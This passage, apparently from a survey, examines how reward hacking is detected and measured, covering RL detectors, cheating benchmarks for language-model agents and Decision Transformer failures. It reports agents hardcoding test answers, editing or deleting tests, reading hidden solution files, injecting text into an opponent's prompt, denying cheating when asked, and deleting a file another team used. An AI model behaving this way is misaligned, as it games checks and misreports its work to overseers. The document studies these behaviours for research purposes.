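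Laidlaw and colleagues show a realistic case in the glucose simulator, where the flawed reward penalizes the cost of insulin. One policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference in each situation, but the patient's typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range. In the glucose and pandemic simulators, penalizing unusual states during training meaningfully improved on the reference, but penalizing unusual actions did not. These results concern training, but they suggest that a detector should compare the states that policies reach as well as their actions.

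### Six automatic detectors

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports the largest attempt to automate detection in ordinary reinforcement learning environments. The first version, from July 2025, used 15,247 episodes from 15 environments and five training algorithms. The environments included Atari games, simulated robots, grid worlds and three environments built to provoke hacking. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes and judged 21.3 per cent of them to contain hacking. Among the labelled episodes, 78.4 per cent of those flagged by a weighted vote of six detectors contained hacking (precision), and the vote flagged 81.7 per cent of those that contained hacking (recall).

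The first detector uses the ratio of proxy to true reward:

1. It calculates the ratio in normal episodes and takes the median as a baseline.
2. It divides a new episode into overlapping windows, each a tenth of the episode's length or ten steps, whichever is longer.
3. It compares the ratio in each window with the baseline and flags the episode if the divergence is above 0.3.

Suppose a boat race rewards collecting bonuses, and a normal boat earns 20 points for every 10 units of progress around the track, a ratio of 2. A boat that circles to collect bonuses may earn 20 points for 1 unit of progress, a ratio of 20. A slow boat that earns 4 points for 2 units of progress still has a ratio of 2, so the detector would distinguish exploitation from poor performance in this case. But a drifting boat that hits a bonus by accident and earns 2 points for 0.1 units of progress also has a ratio of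 20.

The ratio also depends on where each reward scale has its zero. Adding 10 to both totals would change the normal boat's ratio to 1.5 and the circling boat's to about 2.7, though neither boat's behaviour had changed. The ratio is undefined when the true reward is zero and hard to interpret when it is negative, as in three of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments. The published formula is also unclear. It compares the current ratio with the baseline using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, but the baseline is a single number.

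A second detector looks for a breakdown in correlation:

1. It estimates the usual correlation between proxy and true rewards from early training.
2. It calculates the correlation again in windows of 50 steps.
3. It flags a fall of more than 0.5, for example from 0.8 to below 0.3.

Using the correlation between proxy and true rewards avoids the problem with zero points, because adding a constant to either reward does not change the correlation. However, the correlation also does not measure how much true reward the agent earns. If the proxy rewards over three steps are 10, 11 and 12 and the true rewards are −10, −9 and −8, the correlation is perfect even though the agent is doing harm. If the boat makes no progress for 50 steps, the true reward doesn't vary and the correlation is undefined. A very skilled agent may cause a false alarm because its rewards vary so little that most of the variation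 is noise.

These two detectors contributed most to the result. Removing either one lowered the combined F1 score from 0.80 to about 0.76, while removing any of the others lowered it by at most 0.013. F1 is an average of precision and recall that penalizes a low value of either. The two detectors both need a measure of the true goal for every episode, which is usually unavailable. An evaluator who has that measure can also compare the agent's two returns with a reference policy's, without setting any of these thresholds.

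The choice of true objective strongly affects what counts as hacking. For the simulated robots, the experts chose energy efficiency as the true objective. A robot that learned to run fast but wasted energy could count as hacking, even if the environment's original designers only wanted speed. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined true objective.

### Unusual behaviour and incompetence

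The other detectors rely less on the true goal, but several of them could confuse hacking with incompetence. One learns which actions normally follow one another, scores how surprising each new sequence is, and flags episodes that score more than two standard deviations above the average. An agent that presses buttons at random will often score high, but the detector may miss a competent agent that repeats a short, familiar sequence to collect reward.

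Another detector flags scores that are extreme compared with the middle half of past scores. It flags very low scores as well as very high ones, though a very low score is much more likely to mean the agent failed than that it found an exploit. A third examines statistics of the reward signal, such as its variance and sudden jumps. Its threshold is the 90th percentile of scores in the training data, so it would flag about a tenth of similar episodes even if none contained tampering. The last checks whether anything has altered the code or memory used to calculate the reward. Such a change is direct evidence of hacking, but the check covers only one rare kind.

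Shihab and colleagues do not report how often the detectors flag agents that are merely incompetent. The detectors could flag such agents often and still have high overall precision, because the labelled episodes may contain few of them. A useful test would include untrained agents, agents with damaged networks and agents in levels too difficult for them, all labelled as capability failures.

Precision also depends on how common hacking is. If the reported rates apply to all 2,156 labelled episodes, the detectors caught about 375 of the 459 hacking episodes and wrongly flagged about 103 of the other 1,697. In a set of 10,000 episodes with 100 cases of hacking, the same error rates would give about 82 correct flags and 600 false alarms, reducing precision to about 12 per cent.

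The results for individual kinds of hacking are even less certain. Three categories account for almost 90 per cent of the hacking episodes, which leaves only about 47 episodes for reward tampering, exploiting bugs and interfering with the reward process combined. The paper still reports precision and recall to three decimal places for each of these.

Experts did not label the other 13,091 episodes. Shihab and colleagues counted one of these as hacking if at least three detectors flagged it, so these labels cannot be used to check the detectors. The researchers acknowledge this circularity and calculate precision and recall only from the expert labels. However, the figure of 23.7 per cent hacking across all 15,247 episodes depends mostly on the detectors' output. In 18.3 per cent of the episodes without expert labels, one or two detectors raised a flag. The researchers interpret many of these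 as subtle hacking, but they could equally be false alarms.

The detectors also take time to respond. Shihab and colleagues found that 24 per cent of hacking emerged suddenly, with the main change taking 10 to 20 episodes. The average detection delay was 12.3 episodes. If the delay is similar for sudden cases, the warning may come when the change is mostly over.

### The revised study

In January 2026, the same researchers revised the paper and renamed it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The new abstract describes a different method, the Evaluator Stress Test, and reports added experiments on language models.

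| | First version, July 2025 | Revised version, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Six detectors that vote | Evaluator Stress Test |
| Expert-labelled reinforcement learning episodes | 2,156 | 2,156 |
| Precision and recall on those episodes | 78.4% and 81.7% | 78.4% and 81.7% |
| Reduction in hacking from countermeasures | Up to 54.6% | 54.6% |
| Labelled language-model cases | None | 1,200 |
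| Precision and recall on those cases | None | 74.2% and 78.6% |

Two substantially different detectors would be unlikely to have the same precision and recall to a tenth of a percentage point. The reinforcement learning results were probably carried over from the first version, perhaps with the old detectors treated as part of the new framework. The matching figures should therefore not count as independent support for the stress test.

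The new method makes controlled changes to separate real improvement from exploitation of the scoring system. For a language model, a tester might change an answer's formatting while keeping its content. If the score changes a lot, the scoring system is responding to something that should not matter. In a physics simulator, the tester could alter a detail that a bug depends on but ordinary walking does not. Shihab and colleagues add checks that each change preserves the meaning of the task, and report that the changes have to be designed separately for each domain.

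This approach is promising because it can reveal exploitation without a complete measure of the intended goal. But a robot may also lose reward after a small change in friction because it walks badly on the new surface. To rule this out, an evaluator could test an agent of similar skill that is known not to use the bug under the same change. If only the suspected agent loses reward, exploitation is the better explanation.

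## Environments that reveal cheating by language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through tools, for example by running commands and editing files. Its tasks are often open-ended, such as repairing a program, and an automatic grader scores the result. The agent can usually access much more than the task requires, sometimes including the grader's tests, so nobody can list every way to score well without doing the work.

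An agent that cheats can still fail, and the grader then records the same zero as it would for an honest mistake. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that the coding agent Claude Code wrote answers to particular tests into its programs on three problems. In at least two of these cases, the program still failed the tests the agent could see, so a researcher who looked for cheating only among passing programs would have missed them.

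Several groups have built environments where cheating is easier to recognise. Most of these groups test finished models without training them on the tasks, so the score from the visible grader stands in for the training reward. The groups usually report an *exploit rate*, the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

### A score the agent never sees

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a suite of small grid games. In each game, the agent observes a reward function, while a hidden performance function measures what the designers want. The two functions differ in the games about flawed rewards, so those games give both a proxy return and a true return. The designers acknowledge that judging an agent by a function it can't observe can seem unfair. They also had to write each performance function for one particular game, and writing one for open-ended work is much harder.

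Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, reran nine of these games with the grid presented as text. They tested four models over 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. They listed the available actions in the prompts but left out the goal and the rewards, to keep the models from simply imitating safe behaviour.

In one game, the observed reward includes a penalty for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always includes it. All four models scored higher on the observed reward than on the hidden score (28.09 against 13.39 for GPT-5-mini), but they preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. A model exploiting the supervisor's absence would have avoided the shortcut when watched, so these models may not have known about the penalty.

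The results from Boat Race are also mixed. The agent is meant to complete laps, but it earns reward for entering arrow squares, so it can collect reward by stepping back and forth.

| Model in Boat Race | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion parameters), after training | about 22 | about 0 |

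Qwen3-235B-Instruct's result looks more like a capability failure than the clear exploit Çağatan and Zhao describe, because the model also did badly on the observed reward. Telling it to complete laps raised its hidden score to 21.96, closing about 54 per cent of the gap to the Thinking model, which suggests that much of the problem was missing information about the task.

The training results are better evidence of reward hacking. Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward in four games. They used GRPO, an algorithm that runs several episodes from the same start and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All four sizes began near the bottom on both the observed reward and the hidden score. In Boat Race, they learned to step back and forth, which raised the observed reward of the two largest models to about 22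 but left their hidden scores near zero.

None of the standard remedies fixed the problem:

- Giving credit to individual steps instead of whole episodes led to the same behaviour.
- Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the exploit but did not prevent it.
- Showing the model its last 10 steps instead of its last 2 did not help.
- A small bonus for varied output made almost no difference, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

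In both the lap game and the supervisor game, the reward gives the model little or no reason to prefer the intended behaviour once it has found it, so better exploration would not help much. The Thinking model completed laps almost perfectly and earned an observed reward of 24.07, barely more than the 22 that the trained models got by stepping back and forth. In the supervisor game, the shortcut earns more than the safe path whenever the supervisor is away. This seems a simpler explanation than Çağatan and Zhao's conclusion that the models settle on an exploit before they discover the safe behaviour.

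A good hidden score can also be misleading. In a game about accepting interruption, the Thinking model scored 41.27 because it mistook the square that shuts it down for an item to collect and walked into it. This mistake was visible only in the model's reasoning.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) detects cheating without a hidden score by using tests that no honest solution can pass. Its tasks come from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, and LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems. The researchers altered the tests to contradict the written instructions, either by changing one expected answer or by adding a test that conflicts with an existing one. The main prompts told the agent to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone and stop if it found a faulty test. A pass therefore indicates that the agent broke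 the instructions.

Each version contains 349 repair tasks and 103 competition problems. GPT-5, one of the eight models tested, passed 76 per cent of the repair tasks with one changed answer, but only 2.9 per cent of the competition problems with one changed answer. On the repair tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 passed about half.

False positives arise when an altered task turns out to be possible. Zhong and colleagues ran the altered repair tests on the original correct repair and on the unchanged code, and removed any altered task that either could pass. This removed 8.8 per cent of the one-answer changes and 3.4 per cent of the conflicting ones. They could not check the competition problems this way because they had no reference solutions for them. An agent may also pass because it misunderstood the task. One agent said it made its change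 for backward compatibility, and the researchers could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misreading.

These tests show whether a model will break its instructions when honest work cannot succeed, but not how often it cheats when it could succeed honestly. The cheating rate also depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. On competition problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92 per cent with a loose prompt to 1 per cent with the strictest one. On the repair tasks, giving agents an explicit way to flag a faulty task and quit cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. Some agents may therefore have cheated because they found no acceptable way to end the task.

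### Exploits planted in advance

Another approach is to keep the task solvable and plant a few exploits that software can detect. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, did this with 21 text games, such as Wordle and Battleship. They gave each agent a simulated file system containing a way to cheat. In single-player games, this was either a file with the solution or a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, the agent could read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. The environment records every use of an exploit, so no person or language model has to judge the transcript.

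The evaluation covered 12 models, with five sequences of three games in each environment. A sequence counted as a hack if the agent used an exploit in any of the three games.

| Model | Solution file | Bug | Reading instructions | Inserting text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
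| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |

The ranking depends on which exploits the designers chose to plant. GPT-5.4 has a much lower average than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it used the bugs more often. The samples are also small, with five environments containing bugs and about 25 sequences per model. The 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.4's 28 per cent is therefore roughly 12 to 49 per cent.

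Automatic detection can show that an agent read a file or triggered a bug, but not why. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open a file out of curiosity and that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. The prompts also told agents that they had access to the file system without saying which files were off limits. Explicitly banning hacking made it less frequent but did not eliminate it, so confusion about what was allowed probably explains only part of the behaviour.

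Some models' reasoning shows them recognising a rule and then deciding to get around it. Agents that cheated once almost always cheated again in later games. This repetition makes it less likely that the cheating was accidental, although an agent that believed it was allowed to use the file would also keep using it.

False negatives are harder to measure because the environment detects only planted exploits, so an agent that finds an unplanned one counts as honest. Roth and colleagues therefore warn against using the method in complex environments that already contain bugs.

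### An independent audit beside the visible grader

An audit can catch exploits that nobody planned. In *EvilGenie*, agents worked on 154 LiveCodeBench problems in a folder containing the tests and the script that runs them. Gabor and colleagues held back 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to 10. They also checked for changes to the test files and had language models judge the finished code, then reviewed every flagged case themselves.

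The table shows results for the 145 problems whose tests were sound.

| Agent | Honest and correct | Honest but incorrect | Clear reward hacking | Partial shortcut | Deleted the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 77.2% | 21.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 42.1% | 35.2% | 2.1% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) | 58.6% | 37.2% | 0.7% | 0% | 3.4% |

A partial shortcut is a program that passes many of the tests without solving the general problem. Counting these as cheating would raise Claude Code's rate from about 2 per cent to 23 per cent. A check that looked only for changed files would have wrongly counted Gemini's deletions as cheating, because Gemini deleted the tests after its solutions had passed.

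The held-out tests don't reliably separate cheating from ordinary mistakes. Across all 154 problems, 14 programs passed every visible test but failed a held-out one, and four of those were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's partial shortcuts also passed the held-out tests. The Brief's *Do coding agents actually work or just trick the tests?* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in SpecBench, a set of 30 larger programming tasks. Every leading model did almost perfectly on the visible tests but failed hidden ones, for reasons ranging from subtle bugs to a program that had memorised the test cases.

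Language-model judges did better on these short programs. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and missed no known case of cheating, but the researchers did not review all the unflagged programs, so GPT-5 may have missed others. Longer work is harder to judge. The monitors in *ImpossibleBench* caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on competition problems, but 42 to 65 per cent on the repair tasks.

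Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI used a language model to review each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats its results as lower bounds because that monitor may have missed some cases.

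CATCH, a test environment that Wang, Jia and colleagues released in 2026, makes a similar comparison during training. According to *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026), CATCH labels hacking in reinforcement learning on coding tasks by comparing a vulnerable evaluator with an independent audit. The labels are only as accurate as the audit, and held-out tests have a similar limitation.

The audit therefore needs testing too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a search for coding tasks whose tests accept a wrong repair. A language model initially reported 14 such tasks, but the researchers compared its repairs with the known correct ones and found that the tests for three tasks accepted only the correct repair. Without this check, the estimated share of exploitable tasks would have been 28.6 per cent instead of about 22 per cent.

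Ghosh requires every grader to pass a similar check before release. The grader must give honest solutions a score of 1 and scripted cheats a score of 0, and the released tasks have 40 such cheats in total. The grader relies on a record of the agent's actions, which the agent cannot edit. In one task, the honest report is that a test failed. A small model scored 0 in all three episodes of this task because its code was wrong, but it correctly reported the failure in two of them. The record made it possible to distinguish this weak work from a false claim of success.

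Even such a record doesn't show whether a violation was intentional. In another of Ghosh's tasks, Claude models opened a forbidden file in 11 of 24 episodes, usually while searching the whole project for leftover copies of an old key. Some filtered that file out of the search results, as if "don't open" meant "don't display". Adding a paragraph that repeated the limit and ruled out this reading reduced the count to 0 of 24.

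### Could the agent have found the exploit?

A low exploit rate may mean that a model declined to cheat, or that it never found a way to. Suppose one model finds an exploit in 10 per cent of runs and always uses it, while another finds one in 80 per cent and uses it one time in eight. Both have an exploit rate of 10 per cent, but the first would cheat far more if exploits became easier to find.

Roth and colleagues hid the file containing the Wordle solution in six ways, with 30 runs of each. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file in every run when the prompt gave its location, and in none when they had to look for it. At the easiest of those levels, listing the contents of one folder would have revealed it. The models probably could have done that but had no reason to look, so a zero rate can be a poor guide to what a model will do with an exploit it can already see. The models might also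 have taken being told the location as permission to read the file. A cleaner control would tell the model about the exploit and state clearly that using it is against the rules.

In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more, and models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand a difficult task before it can cheat on it.

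Exploit rates are easier to interpret beside a measure of success. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports both for 13 models on data processing, log analysis, program optimisation and file reconstruction. The tasks resemble common evaluation setups and can be solved honestly, but they offer shortcuts such as skipping a required step or using leftover grading data. Each task has a harder version that takes more work to solve honestly but offers the same exploits.

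| Model | Success | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often, so general weakness is unlikely to explain why Opus cheated less. Weakness more plausibly explains why GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cheated less, since they had lower success rates. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero then learned mainly through reinforcement learning, which may have made it more likely to cheat. Thaman notes that their later training also differed in other ways.

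All 13 models cheated more on the harder tasks, including the two that did not cheat on the standard ones. Roth and colleagues also found that harder games usually led to more cheating. Rogero (2026) reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that models may also cheat more severely when they are stuck. A model's low cheating rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence about its behaviour on hard ones.

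A run that produces the right answer by cheating can count in both columns, so the success column does not measure honest success. If the two percentages cover the same runs, o3's honest success rate could be from 76.1 to 87.9 per cent. Roth and colleagues instead report the win rate in games without cheating, which was 58.3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 39.6 per cent for Gemma 4 31B. These two models had almost the same exploit rate, so Gemma's may partly reflect weaker skills. But this win rate can overstate the ability of a model that cheats mainly in hard games, because the remaining games are easier. The breakdown in *EvilGenie* avoids both problems by putting each run in a single category.

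Thaman's detector uses fixed rules. A manual check of 50 flagged runs found three false positives, and in all three the agent had listed a directory but not used what it found. The check found no missed cases among 50 unflagged runs, but a sample that small cannot rule out a miss rate of up to about 6 per cent. That is close to the average exploit rate of 6.5 per cent, so the true average could be nearly twice as high. Tightening access to files and checking the agent's steps more strictly reduced the measured average to 0.8 per cent, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent.

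### Current rates

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker with 17 tests of model safety. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon's rate was 8.0 per cent. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, for GPT-6.2 Astra and the highest, 62.8 per cent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7.

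The gap between top and bottom is too large to be chance, but chance may explain small differences near the top. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. An agent that cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would average 0.8 per cent.

Gray Swan also counts behavior other than grader tampering as an exploit. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. The deletion could be a deliberate shortcut or carelessness, and the exploit rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

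### Why rates from different tests don't match

GPT-5's results depend heavily on the test. The table includes a comparison result that Gabor and colleagues cite from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

| Test of GPT-5 | Honest solution available? | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| *ImpossibleBench*, repair tasks, one changed answer | No | 76% |
| *ImpossibleBench*, competition problems, one changed answer | No | 2.9% |
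| *EvilGenie*, problems with faulty or overly strict tests | Sometimes | 44.4% (4 of 9) |
| *EvilGenie*, problems with sound tests | Yes | 0.7% (1 of 145) |
| METR's research and software tasks | Yes | 2.3% (18 of 789) |

The second and third rows both use LiveCodeBench problems, but their rates differ widely. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to write in a correct answer that the test doesn't expect than a wrong answer. Their sample of nine problems is also very small.

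The measured rate of cheating also depends on the unit counted. Roth and colleagues count a sequence of three games as a hack if the agent cheats in any of them, so an agent that cheated independently in 10 per cent of games would have a rate of 27 per cent.

The prompt, the tools and the ease of finding an exploit also vary between tests. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classed 57.1 per cent of runs by seven leading agents as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this rate by 6.2 percentage points, whereas a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate in *ImpossibleBench* by 91 points.

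Even within one test, exploits can distort comparisons of ability, because a grader that accepts them can rank an honest model below a weaker one that cheats. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that loopholes effectively penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely.

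## How offline sequence models fail

An online agent that pursues a proxy has usually earned reward for doing so. A Decision Transformer learns only from recorded data, and its users set a target reward each time they run it. It can learn a proxy too, but it can also fail by responding badly to that target.

### From recorded episodes to a requested return

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, describe a method with four steps:

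1. For each step of each recorded episode, calculate the *return-to-go*, the total reward from that step to the end.
2. Write the episode as a sequence: return-to-go, state, action, return-to-go, state, action, and so on.
3. Train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action from the return-to-go and state just before it and a limited number of earlier steps.
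4. At test time, give the model a starting state and a requested return. Carry out the action it predicts, subtract the resulting reward from the request, and repeat.

For example, a mouse moves along a corridor of four squares, A, B, C and D, with cheese on D. It loses 1 point for each move, and the episode ends when it reaches the cheese. In the only recording, the mouse starts on B, goes left to A, then turns round and walks to D.

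| Step | Return-to-go | Square | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | B | Left |
| 2 | −3 | A | Right |
| 3 | −2 | B | Right |
| 4 | −1 | C | Right |

In the only training episode, the mouse stood on B twice. It went left when the return-to-go was −4 and right when it was −2. If a user starts the model on B and requests −2, the model therefore predicts "right". The reward for that move is −1, so the request becomes −2 − (−1) = −1, and the model predicts "right" again. The mouse reaches the cheese with a return of −2, which is better than in the training episode. A request of −4 would reproduce the detour. A model given only the current square, without the return-to-go, would go left from B half the time and average a return of −4.

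In a similar but larger experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model on random walks through a graph, with no expert examples. The model found shortest paths when they requested the highest possible return.

An online agent trained with PPO would try both directions and become more likely to go right because that incurs a smaller penalty. A Decision Transformer's training does not reward it for choosing the direction with the smaller penalty. Its training error measures only how well it predicts the recorded actions, including the bad ones.

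Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show what a perfectly trained model would do with unlimited recordings. In state s, with a requested return g, it takes action a with probability

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g\mid s)}$$

Here β is the behaviour of the people or programs that produced the data, and P_β gives the probability of each return when they act. The model starts from their behaviour and shifts towards actions that often preceded the requested return. It never takes an action that none of them took.

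The formula is not specific to transformers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a much smaller network, also trained on requested returns, that matched the Decision Transformer on most simulated walking and running tasks. Failures caused by the requested return should therefore also affect other models trained this way.

### Where a proxy can enter

An offline sequence model can learn from its recordings to exploit a flawed reward, but whether it does can depend on the return the user requests. Suppose an ideal Decision Transformer is trained on recordings of the cleaning robot described earlier, with each step treated as a separate episode. The robot earned a training reward of 1 for sweeping and 2 for covering its dirt sensor. With the trained model, it always sweeps if the user requests a return of 1, but if the user requests 2, it always covers the sensor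 and its true return falls from 1 to 0. If the recordings had never shown the sensor being covered, no request would have produced that behaviour.

An offline sequence model can also learn a proxy when the reward is correct, as an agent trained online can. If the cheese is in the corner in every recording, the model may learn to associate a high return with the corner instead of the cheese.

The recorders' habits can also mislead the model, even when nothing in the environment happens by chance, as an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues shows. On the better of two branches, each correct move earns 1 point, but the recorders made the correct move only 10 per cent of the time. On the worse branch, a correct move earns half a point, and they made it 50 per cent of the time. Earning 3 points takes three correct moves on the better branch, which has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001, or six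 on the worse branch, which has a probability of 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016. If the recorders chose the branches equally often, a model asked for 3 points is about 16 times as likely to take the worse branch as the better one.

The model chooses the worse branch because the recorders were more reliable there, but an observer might think it had learned to value something on that branch. Requesting a return too high for the worse branch to produce would correct the choice. But when episodes last 20 steps, at most about one recording in ten billion earns that much, so the model would have almost nothing to learn from.

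### Lucky episodes

Chance creates a more serious problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates it with a game that offers two gambles and a safe action. Each gamble has two equally likely payoffs, 5 or −15 for the large one and 1 or −6 for the small one. The safe action always pays 1. The training data records random choices among the three actions.

| Requested return | What an ideal model does | Average return |
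|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always takes the large gamble | −5 |
| 1 | Plays safe two-thirds of the time, otherwise takes the small gamble | −0.17 |
| −6 | Always takes the small gamble | −2.5 |
| −15 | Always takes the large gamble | −5 |

Only the large gamble ever paid 5, so a model asked for a return of 5 chooses it. Asking for 1 doesn't fix the problem, because the safe action always paid 1 and the small gamble paid 1 half the time, so a third of the recordings with a return of 1 contain the small gamble. The model therefore takes that gamble a third of the time. The gamble returns −2.5 on average, so the model's average return is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5), or about −0.17. More recordings would not help, because these figures already assume unlimited data.

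In the experiment, a Decision Transformer's best average return was −0.02. CQL, an offline method that estimates the value of each action, learned to avoid risk and got a return of 1.

The large gamble loses half the time, but none of the recordings that returned 5 contain a loss, so a model asked for 5 imitates only episodes in which the gamble won. Paster and colleagues prove that such a model can reliably achieve a recorded outcome only if knowing the outcome reveals nothing extra about how the chance events turned out. Their method, ESPER, groups episodes so that an episode's group reveals nothing about luck, then replaces each episode's return with its group's average. In the gambling game, the three actions would get values of −5, −2.5 and 1, and a request for 1 would select the safe action.

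The same weakness appeared in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random. The Decision Transformer won 57 per cent of games and ESPER won 81 per cent. Training the Decision Transformer on all five million recorded steps, rather than 5 per cent of them, didn't improve its performance.

Even a little chance can do damage. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the gap between the requested return and the average return achieved by

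$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

where ε is the largest chance that a step departs from its usual result, α is the share of recordings with the requested return, and H is the number of steps. With rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01, α = 0.1 and H = 10, the bound is 12. No episode can earn more than 10, so the bound guarantees nothing.

A better request doesn't always exist. In another of their examples, a good action gives a reward of 1 with 99 per cent probability and a bad one does so with 1 per cent probability, but the recorders took the good action only 1 per cent of the time. The two actions are equally common among recordings that earned 1, so a model asked for 1 chooses each half the time and earns 0.5 on average. Asking for 0 would make the result worse. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) adds that, in environments with chance,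 designers can't read the best request directly off the recordings and have to estimate it.

When a model keeps taking the large gamble, this is closer to a capability failure than a proxy-objective failure. The reward is correct and the situation is familiar, but the model can't turn a request for reward into actions that earn it. It would take the same gamble if the user requested −15. The behavior still looks like a preference for risk, and if an evaluator scored the model on the number of gambles taken, it would show the usual pattern of a proxy-objective failure, with a high proxy return and a low true return.

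### Weak opponents

An opponent's mistakes can mislead a model in the same way as good luck. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which the player chooses one of two moves and the opponent replies. In the recorded games, the opponent replied at random, and both moves sometimes earned the maximum of 6. Against the best replies, the first move earns 0 and the second earns 1. A Decision Transformer asked for 6 may therefore choose either move. ESPER does worse, because the first move has the higher average against a random opponent.

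Their alternative replaces each recorded return with an estimate of the player's return if the opponent chose the most damaging reply in the data and the player then continued as well as possible. They compared the three methods in Connect Four, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The recorded games mixed strong and nearly random play. The test opponents made the best move on a fixed share of turns and a random move on the rest.

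| Opponent's share of best moves | Decision Transformer | ESPER | Tang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 70% | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| 100% | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

The falling scores are weak evidence by themselves, because any player does worse against stronger opponents. The differences within each row are more informative, because all three methods learned from the same games. Changing only the return labels raised the average result against the 70 per cent opponent from −0.57 to 0.02.

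This failure resembles goal misgeneralization more than the gambling failure does, because the reward is correct, the opponents are new, and the model competently sets traps that only a careless player would fall into. I would still call it a false belief about the opponent, like the medical system's false belief about its patients, because the model's tactics would win against an opponent who played as badly as the recorded ones.

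### Requests that have little effect

Sometimes a model does much the same thing whatever return the user requests. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, requested seven evenly spaced returns from near the bottom of each dataset's range to near the top, and scaled that range to 100 points. In the HalfCheetah running task, a Decision Transformer missed its requests by an average of 7.2 points when trained on recordings from many stages of another agent's training, and by 36.9 when trained on recordings from a single mediocre agent. A model that always earned the midpoint would miss by an average of 28.6, so the request was of little use in the second case. Recordings of similar quality give a model few examples of how high-return and low-return behaviour differ.

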